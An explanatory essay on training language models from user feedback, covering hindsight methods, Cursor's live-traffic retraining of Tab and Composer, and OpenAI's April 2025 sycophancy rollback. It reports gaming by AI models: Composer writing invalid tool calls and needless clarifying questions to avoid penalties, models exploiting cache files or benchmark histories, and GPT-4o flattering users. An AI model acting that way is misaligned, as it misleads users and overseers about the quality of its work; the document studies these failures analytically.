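|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
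| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The mistake was to continue after "YES", so nearly all the penalty falls on the comma. If the only alternative at that point was to stop, the original policy stopped with probability 0.40 and the hindsight version with probability 0.97. Training moves the original policy's probability towards 0.97. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole reply, including the correct "YES".

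If the next message has nothing to do with the reply, the hint should change very little. When a user followed a request for an email with a multiplication problem, the signals were close to zero. This lets the method use ordinary conversations without first identifying which messages are feedback.

The main experiments were offline. The team trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback, and then on 14,000 chosen at random. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights:

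| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and even smaller on random conversations, which are closer to a company's logs. A 4-billion-weight version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and code. The logged replies came from older GPT models, so the data was not on-policy. Training the smaller model to imitate those replies cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the benefit did not come from copying them.

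The method worked much faster when a model adapted to one simulated user. After 50 interactions, a judge rated its replies as better suited to that user's taste than the original model's in more than 85 per cent of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed, the model adapted to the new taste. But the user and the judge were both language models, and the judge was told to consider style and ignore factual correctness.

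### Choosing which feedback deserves an update

Hindsight works on the whole message, but one message can contain several kinds of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the chatbot's own starting model to split each message into separate points and sort them. A point is a fix if every fully valid answer to the original request would have to meet it, such as a length limit that the reply ignored. It is a refinement if it is compatible with the request but optional, such as a wish for a kitchen analogy. A point that supports no update, such as a request for an unrelated poem, is unusable. In one set of real feedback, the model classed 19 per cent of points as fixes, 43 per cent as refinements and 38 per cent as unusable.

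Fixes change the chatbot's default behaviour through hindsight self-distillation. Refinements train a second component that reads each new reply at serving time and decides whether to suggest a change. Together, these raised Qwen3-8B's average score on a benchmark with simulated users from 49.2 to 55.9, while hindsight training on whole messages raised it to 49.6. In a test with another model, training on fixes and refinements in the same way scored about two points lower than separating them.

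The improvement was smaller with real feedback. That other model gained 3.8 points on IFEval but only 1.1 points in its win rate against logged replies to similar users, as scored by Peng and colleagues' reward model. Li and colleagues offer a likely reason. A language model rated the feedback relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0 per cent of the simulated tasks but only 50.4 per cent of the real ones. Results from simulated users, including the fast personalisation above, probably overstate how much a company would gain from its customers' feedback.

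### One rating per task, or no view of the task at all

An assistant that edits files or runs code may get only one rating for an hour of work. A poor rating shows that the attempt failed but gives no example of a better one. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, save a copy of the files before each task. After the user rates the result, the assistant makes seven more attempts, each in a separate copy of the files. A frozen version of the original model uses the rated attempt and the user's comment to write a marking scheme, then scores the new attempts against it. The assistant learns from the differences between the scores.

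The new scores tend to be too generous, so the team doesn't mix them with the user's rating. For example, an attempt the user rated 0.5 would look below average beside new attempts that averaged 0.6, even if the marking scheme would have given it 0.7.

In a stream of 1,800 simulated research tasks with frequent updates, learning from extra attempts raised the average score by 10.7 points over an assistant that never learned, while learning from the single rated attempt raised it by 5.6. On office tasks, the extra attempts raised the score by 4.5 points, while the single attempt lowered it by 0.4. The extra attempts clearly help, but they bring back a separate judge, because the user's one rating guides a model that does the rest of the scoring.

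Sometimes the company can't rerun a task because it took place on the user's system. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have the model read logs of its attempts and write down general lessons. They then train the model to act as if it had the lessons, even when it isn't given them. The new version goes back into use, and its logs supply the next round of lessons.

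The Microsoft team tested this on two small puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover. On one, the share of puzzles a model solved rose from 7.5 per cent to 21.4 per cent after training on lessons, but only to 7.8 per cent after training on raw logs. Another model did better with lessons from its own attempts (31.1 per cent) than with those from a larger model (22.7 per cent). The games always gave accurate feedback, which users don't always do. The company also still needs the logs, so the method doesn't protect the privacy of their contents.

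### When a user corrects a true statement

When the user is right, a written correction is a better training target than a click. But if a chatbot says the capital of Australia is Canberra and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney," training on that correction would push the chatbot toward a wrong answer.

Under KTO, a thumbs-down would lower the probability of that correct reply, but the lost probability could go to any other reply, including another correct one such as "The capital is Canberra." The rewriting method may do worse. If the chatbot accepts the user's correction, it writes a reply that names Sydney, and DPO then trains it to prefer that reply to the true one. The reward model may catch the error, but only if it scores the false rewrite lower. Meta's rewriting prompt includes an instruction to follow safety and ethical guidelines whatever the user suggests, but no similar instruction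 about facts.

With hindsight training, the result depends on how easily the chatbot gives in to a user's objection. Suppose it gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 before the objection. If the objection lowers this only to 0.97, the signal is −0.01 and almost nothing changes. If it lowers the probability to 0.30, the signal is −1.18. Giving in to one mistaken user then changes what the chatbot tells everyone, including people who never objected. The hint makes this more likely because it includes an instruction to use the user's message to guide the answer.

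Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. If that user is convinced that the answer is Sydney, the reward favours the false answer. They warn that the method can't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, so a deliberate liar could exploit the same weakness. Training barely changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (from 36.6 to 36.5 per cent). This result is reassuring about ordinary logs, in which few users dispute true answers, but it doesn't show what happens when users do dispute them.

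Li and colleagues' sorting step offers some protection against false corrections. Its instructions state that a user asking for something is not evidence that the original request required it. A model that reliably names Canberra as Australia's capital should therefore judge that a valid answer need not say Sydney. But the same model does the sorting, so the check works best on facts it already has right. The model is least able to recognise a false correction where its own answers are wrong, which is also where corrections are most valuable.

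Tan and colleagues tested misleading feedback at rates of up to 80 per cent, and their assistant still beat both the untrained model and a version that ignored the feedback. If most of the feedback had been harmful, ignoring it should have worked better, so the misleading comments may still have contained useful details. The marking scheme also drew on the task and the files, which could contradict a false comment. A question about a capital city comes with no files to check the feedback against.

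A written correction is safer to train on than a click when it concerns something the user has the final say on, such as length, tone or a missed instruction. A correction on a matter of fact can be more dangerous than a click, because a mistaken user gives the model a specific falsehood to learn. A company could train directly on corrections about preferences and instructions, and use factual corrections only as a reason to check the answer against a reliable source.

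*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding tool at Tencent that learns offline from the code developers finally leave in place after accepting, editing or ignoring its suggestions. Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Developers have a reason to get the code right, because they have to work with it afterwards. Even so, the team warns that developers may leave quick workarounds in place, which the training would teach the tool to suggest to others.

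## Retraining on live traffic at Cursor

Tencent trained its coding tool offline, on records of what developers had already done. The company behind Cursor, another coding assistant, releases a new checkpoint to users, trains it on their reactions, and releases the updated version a few hours later. Training on live traffic, in the strict sense, means repeating that cycle so that every update uses reactions to the version being updated.

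Cursor is a tool for programmers, not a general chatbot. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor announced in 2026 that SpaceX had bought the company, and that by 30 November the product had been renamed Grok Build. The company described its training methods under the old name. It has applied them to Tab, which suggests the next edit while a developer types, and to Composer, which carries out whole tasks.

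### When Tab should suggest nothing

Tab runs each time a developer types a character or moves the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, the developer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 the system handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Developers give feedback without extra effort, because ignoring a suggestion and continuing to type counts as rejecting it. Nearly every suggestion therefore gets a label, while users give a heart to only about one in a thousand of Meta AI's replies.

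Wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes nothing in the code reveals what the developer will do next. GitHub Copilot, an older assistant, dealt with this by adding a filter. A small separate model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the last suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it trained Tab with a reward that encourages accepted suggestions and discourages rejected ones. In a simplified version that the company uses to explain the idea, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

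$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. A policy that maximises the average reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. For any other threshold t, the reward would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Tab never has to output an estimate of the chance of acceptance, although it presumably learns something like one internally.

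This simple reward would favour trivial suggestions. A closing bracket with a 95 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a ten-line function with a 50 per cent chance earns only 0.25, even though the function saves far more typing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more edits there.

The new Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before but were interrupted less often. If they had previously accepted 30 out of 100, they would now accept 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

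### The policy gradient and the trouble with old data

Cursor updates Tab with a policy gradient, a rule for changing a policy's weights so that its average reward rises. Let s be the situation (here, the developer's code), a the action (a particular suggestion, or none), R(s, a) the reward, and θ the weights of the policy π. The average reward J(θ) rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

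For each logged action, the training software finds the change in the weights that would make that action more likely and multiplies the change by the reward. It then averages the results. This makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The software can estimate this average directly from the logs, without a reward model or any other model of the user.

The subscript under the 𝔼 is what makes frequent releases necessary. It means that the average covers actions drawn from the current policy. Logs from an older version contain the suggestions that the older version preferred, and can push the weights the wrong way. Suppose Tab can make suggestion A or suggestion B in some situation, and each has its own adjustable score that determines its probability:

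| | Suggestion A | Suggestion B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 65% | 45% |
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| How often the old version showed it | 10% | 90% |
| How often the current version shows it | 50% | 50% |
| Push on its score, using the old version's logs | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Push on its score, using the current version's logs | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The push on each score is the suggestion's share of the logs times its average reward, minus its current probability times the average reward across the logs. With the old logs, the push on A's score is 0.1 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.22 = −0.07. Training on them would make the worse suggestion more common, only because the old version had shown it nine times as often as A.

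Engineers can correct for this by multiplying each logged reward by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one, which is 5 for A and 0.56 for B. The correction becomes unreliable for long outputs. If the current version makes each token of a 1,000-token reply 1 per cent more likely, the ratio for the whole reply is about 21,000, and a few such replies can dominate the update. Cursor collects fresh data instead. In 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and gather the reactions for the next step.

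RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. The team had too few real users, so a language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. After training on about 3,000 examples, the small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, which beat a 32-billion-weight model from the same family. But the same language model supplied the training rewards and graded the final test. The experiment shows that the algorithm can learn from one scored suggestion per request, but it is weak evidence of how people would react.

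### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor does most of Composer's training before training it on live traffic. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explains that the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks.

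Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gives one reason for that order in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback to learn from. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the computing infrastructure, adds that a simulator can run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them. A live request allows only one attempt, and if it goes badly, a customer has to deal with the result. But simulations don't include a real customer, and Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that models built to imitate users introduce errors of their own.

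Each live cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts what the users did into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' work, and releases the checkpoint if it finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. Even with on-policy data, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch. Live training also uses hardware inefficiently, because the processors sit idle until users react to the newest version. Cursor's simulated training avoids most of this idle time by allowing slightly outdated data.

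The tests before release can miss a slow decline. Suppose they can't detect a drop of less than half a point, and the company releases four checkpoints a day. If it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, quality could fall by almost ten points in five days without any checkpoint failing a test. Also comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older one would catch the decline.

An A/B test on an earlier version, Composer 1.5, showed modest improvements. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13 per cent less often, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or starting rates for these figures. The shorter delays may account for some of the drop in complaints, since Chai found that one extra second of waiting shortened conversations.

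### Two reward hacks

Composer acts by writing tool calls, short pieces of text in a fixed format that make other software read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples carried no penalty.

The policy gradient explains how this can happen even though no example rewards a broken call. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30 per cent chance of completing a task. A genuine attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so other actions, including broken calls, become more likely. Tab learned to show nothing in much the same way, because a suggestion that developers were likely to reject earned less than showing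 nothing. Cursor had intended this for Tab, but Composer's broken calls were an unintended result of data cleaning. The company fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and a clarifying question contains no edits to penalise, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Developers do want questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward would eventually have discouraged asking. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, which would otherwise have collapsed.

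Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula, but one option would be a small penalty for each question. With the rewards in the example above, asking a question without a penalty has a higher expected reward than any edit with less than a 50 per cent chance of success. With a penalty of 0.4, asking is better only when that chance is below 30 per cent. However, a flat penalty would discourage useful questions as much as needless ones.

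This hack also makes the A/B results harder to interpret. If a model edits only when it is confident, a larger share of its edits will survive, even if it gets less done. The published A/B results don't include the number of edits each version made, so readers can't rule this out.

### Do live users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step between the user's action and the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish.

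For this to work, the hack has to damage something the user cares about, the user has to notice, and the company has to record the user's reaction and interpret it correctly. Jackson and colleagues also assume that the reward "truly captures what users want". A higher reward would then mean a better model by definition, but reward hacking happens where the reward fails to do this, so they are assuming the problem away.

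Cursor's own examples are weak support for the claim. The company was discarding the training examples with broken tool calls, so any annoyance those calls caused users couldn't affect the reward. Monitoring revealed the excess of clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention a user complaint in either case.

Engineers also catch hacks in simulations, where there are no users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it. On one task, the model used a leftover cache file to work out how a deleted function had been declared. On another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct missing code. Cursor found both tricks with automated monitoring tools. While training Composer 2, its engineers had also noticed the model putting long reasoning into code comments, and they sometimes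 added new rewards to stop such habits. Close monitoring seems to have done more to expose hacks than the presence of real users.

Live training does have an advantage over simulation, though, because it doesn't reward tricks that work only in a simulation. One such trick is recovering a deleted feature from a cache, which can't work when a customer wants a new feature because no deleted copy exists. Cassano says models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

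How many users have to notice a hack before training suppresses it depends on the rewards. Suppose a trick earns 0.25 more than a genuine reply when the user doesn't notice it and 0.75 less when the user does. If a share v of users notice, the average advantage of the trick is

$$0.25(1-v) - 0.75v = 0.25 - v$$

Training suppresses the trick if more than a quarter of users notice it and reinforces it otherwise. If users enjoy the trick, noticing it carries no penalty, so training reinforces it no matter how many notice.

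### Code, advice and companionship

Programmers are unusually well placed to notice failures. Compile errors appear within seconds, tests catch many other errors, and colleagues may review the code. Programmers also have to keep working with the code themselves, so v should be at least as high here as in any other use of chatbots.

Even so, a passing test doesn't show how a model got its answer. Cursor audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63 per cent of its successes instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. A customer may be happy with a fix the model looked up, but a security hole that no test covers is a bigger problem,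 because the edit that introduced it can stay in the codebase for months and count as a success throughout.

Feedback can also come too soon to reflect a bug. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a bug surfaces after three weeks, Cursor could have released about 100 new checkpoints by then. The user would be complaining about a version that no longer exists, and the edit's original reward would have influenced every checkpoint since.

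Fewer mistakes come to light when a chatbot gives advice. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may need a year to find out how the decision turned out, and will never know how the alternative would have gone. Any thumbs-up comes within minutes, when the user can judge only whether the answer sounded sensible. Even a user who later regrets the decision is unlikely to go back and rate the old reply.

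A companion app may have no separate result to check, because the user's feelings during the chat are most of what the app provides. If a character makes someone feel guilty for leaving, the person may not see this as manipulation, or may enjoy feeling needed. Cursor's argument is reasonable for a failed build, but it gets weaker as the user's approval becomes the only evidence of whether a reply was good.

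### The wider case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will come to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Cursor's training on live traffic is a small example of this. Silver and Sutton expect the supply of useful human data to run out. They also argue that human judgement limits what a system can learn, because an expert who rates a plan before anyone tries it can't reward a good idea they fail to appreciate. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with proof-checking software.

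Silver and Sutton want rewards to be "grounded", meaning that they measure what an action caused. User feedback can qualify, as when someone who eats a cake reports how it tasted. An expert who only reads the recipe is guessing, and many user signals are closer to that guess. A developer who presses Tab is judging code before running it, and a heart on financial advice comes before anyone has acted on it. An edit that survives in the codebase is better grounded. So is a heart on a joke, because the joke was meant to please the person who sent the heart.

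Better grounding usually takes longer, which conflicts with the need for on-policy data, because the longer a company waits to see what a reply led to, the more its current model will differ from the one that wrote the reply. Cursor expects to face this problem as Composer takes on tasks that last for hours. Jackson and colleagues think feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Cassano says the company will eventually have to lengthen its retraining cycle.

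Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit, because people can correct a badly chosen reward over time. In their proposal, a neural network combines measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the measurements might be heart rate, sleep and steps. The network then adjusts how it combines them based on the user's satisfaction. If a system started pursuing the wrong goal and people showed concern, the reward would change before the damage became too great. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when a system acts on its own for long periods.

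Like Cursor's bug reports, this form of correction works only if someone notices the problem and objects to it. A user who is happier with easier targets could gradually teach the fitness assistant to reward less exercise. Silver and Sutton's list of possible grounded signals includes likes, visits and profit as well as exam results and error rates. A system that maximised likes would have the same problems as one trained on hearts.

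### Why general chatbots have not followed

No maker of a general-purpose chatbot has published an account of retraining it on users' reactions every few hours. In 2025 the Tab team wrote that most other companies trained on fixed datasets or paid labels and released new models every few months. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT through separate releases. Cursor's new owner, SpaceXAI, also presents its general model as a named release built in successive stages of training (*Introducing Grok 4.6*, 2026). Chai's three-hour feedback loop is the nearest equivalent among companion apps, but three hours seems to be how long the company takes to judge a new version, not how often it retrains one.

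One likely obstacle for a chatbot is the supply of labels. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles about 33 million in two hours, and users accept or reject every suggestion it shows. A chatbot with the same traffic would collect about 33,000 hearts in that time if its users gave them at the same rate as Meta AI's.

Testing is probably a bigger obstacle. Cursor can try each checkpoint on coding problems before releasing it. A chatbot company would need an equally quick way to tell whether its chatbot's advice had become worse for the people who follow it. Users' approval can't provide that test, because the training has just raised it.

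## Flattery and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that users had liked in testing. The company withdrew it within days because the chatbot had started to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them.

### What counts as sycophancy

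A sycophantic reply is worse than an honest one would have been, and it errs in a way the user would like. A chatbot that wrongly tells an author their novel is dull is mistaken but not sycophantic, and one that praises a good novel isn't sycophantic either, because the praise pleases the author without misleading them.

Suppose someone asks about a plan for a café whose rent would be higher than its likely sales:

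| Behaviour | Example reply | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "I can see how much work you've put into this. The rent is more than you're likely to take in, though." | None |
| Politeness | "It might be worth checking the rent, which looks higher than your likely sales." | None, though very soft wording can hide it |
| Honest agreement | "Yes, you're right to worry about the rent." | None, because the user has already spotted the problem |
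| Sycophancy | "This is a brilliant plan, and you should sign the lease." | Reversed to please the user |

One way to detect sycophancy is to keep the work the same and change only what the user seems to want. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini this way, asking it for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. When the user claimed to like the work, the feedback became more positive in 94.7 per cent of the comparisons that showed a difference. When the user claimed to dislike it, the figure was 2.2 per cent. A chatbot that praised everyone equally would pass this test, so researchers also need an outside standard, such as known facts or the judgement of other people.

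Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of users' actions and self-image. Even a reply that disagrees with the user can be sycophantic in this sense. If a user says "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still tells them what they hope to hear. The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time of the April update, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

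People can tell sycophancy from enthusiasm, at least when the sycophancy is strong. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots with high and low levels of sycophancy. Ratings of the two groups differed by about two standard deviations on uncritical agreement and on obsequiousness, but by less than half a standard deviation on excitement.

### How OpenAI built and tested its updates

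OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o, which had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024. Engineers tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one new version. They trained a base model to imitate good replies, then used reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. The rewards measured whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it.

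The April version combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The training was offline. The company's post doesn't explain how it turned the clicks into a reward or how heavily it weighted that reward.

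Before release, OpenAI put each candidate through automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and through safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also chatted with the model in what the company called "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users to compare thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

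### From HH to the rollback

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers created many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The share of people who returned each day or week had by then become an important measure of success at the company.

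The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH "felt off". It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI has acknowledged that some testers found the behaviour slightly off, but says that none explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem without recording it as a test result.

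OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite its testers' unease. It began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

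By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery without retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring GG, a version from late March. The rollback took about 24 hours.

People in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked, perhaps partly because an average can rise while a minority becomes very unhappy. Another reason may be that flattery is easier to recognise when someone else receives it. Praise for your own business plan may seem deserved until you see the same chatbot praise soggy cereal. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses users' discussions of ChatGPT, describes people who no longer knew which of its replies to believe, and others who lost confidence in their own work after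 realising that its praise was empty. People in an A/B test click before they have had time to realise this.

### How a small reward for liking can favour flattery

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement issued within days of the rollback, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer post of 2 May says that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain the failure more simply, saying that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

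A small example shows how these explanations fit together. Suppose the total reward gives a weight of w to how much users like a reply and 1 − w to its quality:

$$\text{reward} = w \times \text{liking} + (1-w) \times \text{quality}$$

If the reward gives liking a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, a candid reply that scores 0.8 for quality and 0.3 for liking has a total of 0.8 − 0.5w. A flattering reply that scores 0.7 for quality and 0.9 for liking has a total of 0.7 + 0.2w. The flattering reply has the higher total when 0.7w exceeds 0.1, or when w is greater than 1/7 (about 14 per cent).

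| Weight on liking (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 0.775 | 0.710 |
| 0.15 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
| 0.30 | 0.650 | 0.760 |

The threshold is low because flattery raises the liking score by 0.6 and lowers the quality score by only 0.1. If flattery lowered the second reply's quality score to 0.5, the threshold would rise to one third.

The table also shows how changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose engineers add three new rewards, each with a weight of 0.05, and all three favour agreeable replies as strongly as liking does. The candid reply still wins comfortably with any one of them, but with all three, w is 0.15 and the flattering reply wins. In this arithmetic, giving liking more weight is the same change as weakening the quality reward, so OpenAI and the Times may be describing the same mistake.

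Just past the threshold, training would barely change the chatbot. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flattering reply over the candid one by $e^{(\text{difference in reward})/\beta}$. At w = 0.15 the difference is 0.005 and the odds rise by 5 per cent. At w = 0.30 the difference is 0.11 and the odds triple. Flattery as blatant as HH's suggests that w was well past the threshold or that the penalty was weak.

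### What the accounts of the cause leave open

Neither account shows how much each change contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain HH with one change removed at a time and measure the sycophancy of each version. It has published no such comparison and calls its own explanation an "early assessment".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the restored version, was itself sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, it can't have caused GG's sycophancy. However, OpenAI described thumbs data in its first statement as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may have learned from it in some other way.

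The A/B test may also have contributed, because releasing the candidate that users like best amounts to best-of-N selection on whole chatbots. If OpenAI chose earlier updates the same way, this selection could have made GG sycophantic even without a thumbs reward.

Models can show some sycophancy before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using benchmarks for giving in to pushback, echoing opinions and affirming users in personal matters. Models that had only learned to imitate example replies scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which raised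 one model's rate of echoing opinions from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

These results make it less likely that human approval is the only source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out OpenAI's thumbs reward as a cause, because the open models' preference training didn't use millions of clicks from people rating replies to their own questions. HH was also noticeably more sycophantic than a version of the same model released a month earlier, so something OpenAI changed that month increased the sycophancy.

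### Do people reward flattery?

Evidence that people tend to favor sycophantic replies predates the ChatGPT episode. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found, in existing preference data, that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one.

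Agreement is sometimes appropriate, however, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets with attention to whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Preference data therefore creates some pressure towards flattery, but part of what looks like a preference for flattery is a preference for replies that are right to agree.

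Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out how flattery affects those who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. These are the effects of approval compared with disapproval:

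| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments they also said they were 13 per cent more likely to return with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones.

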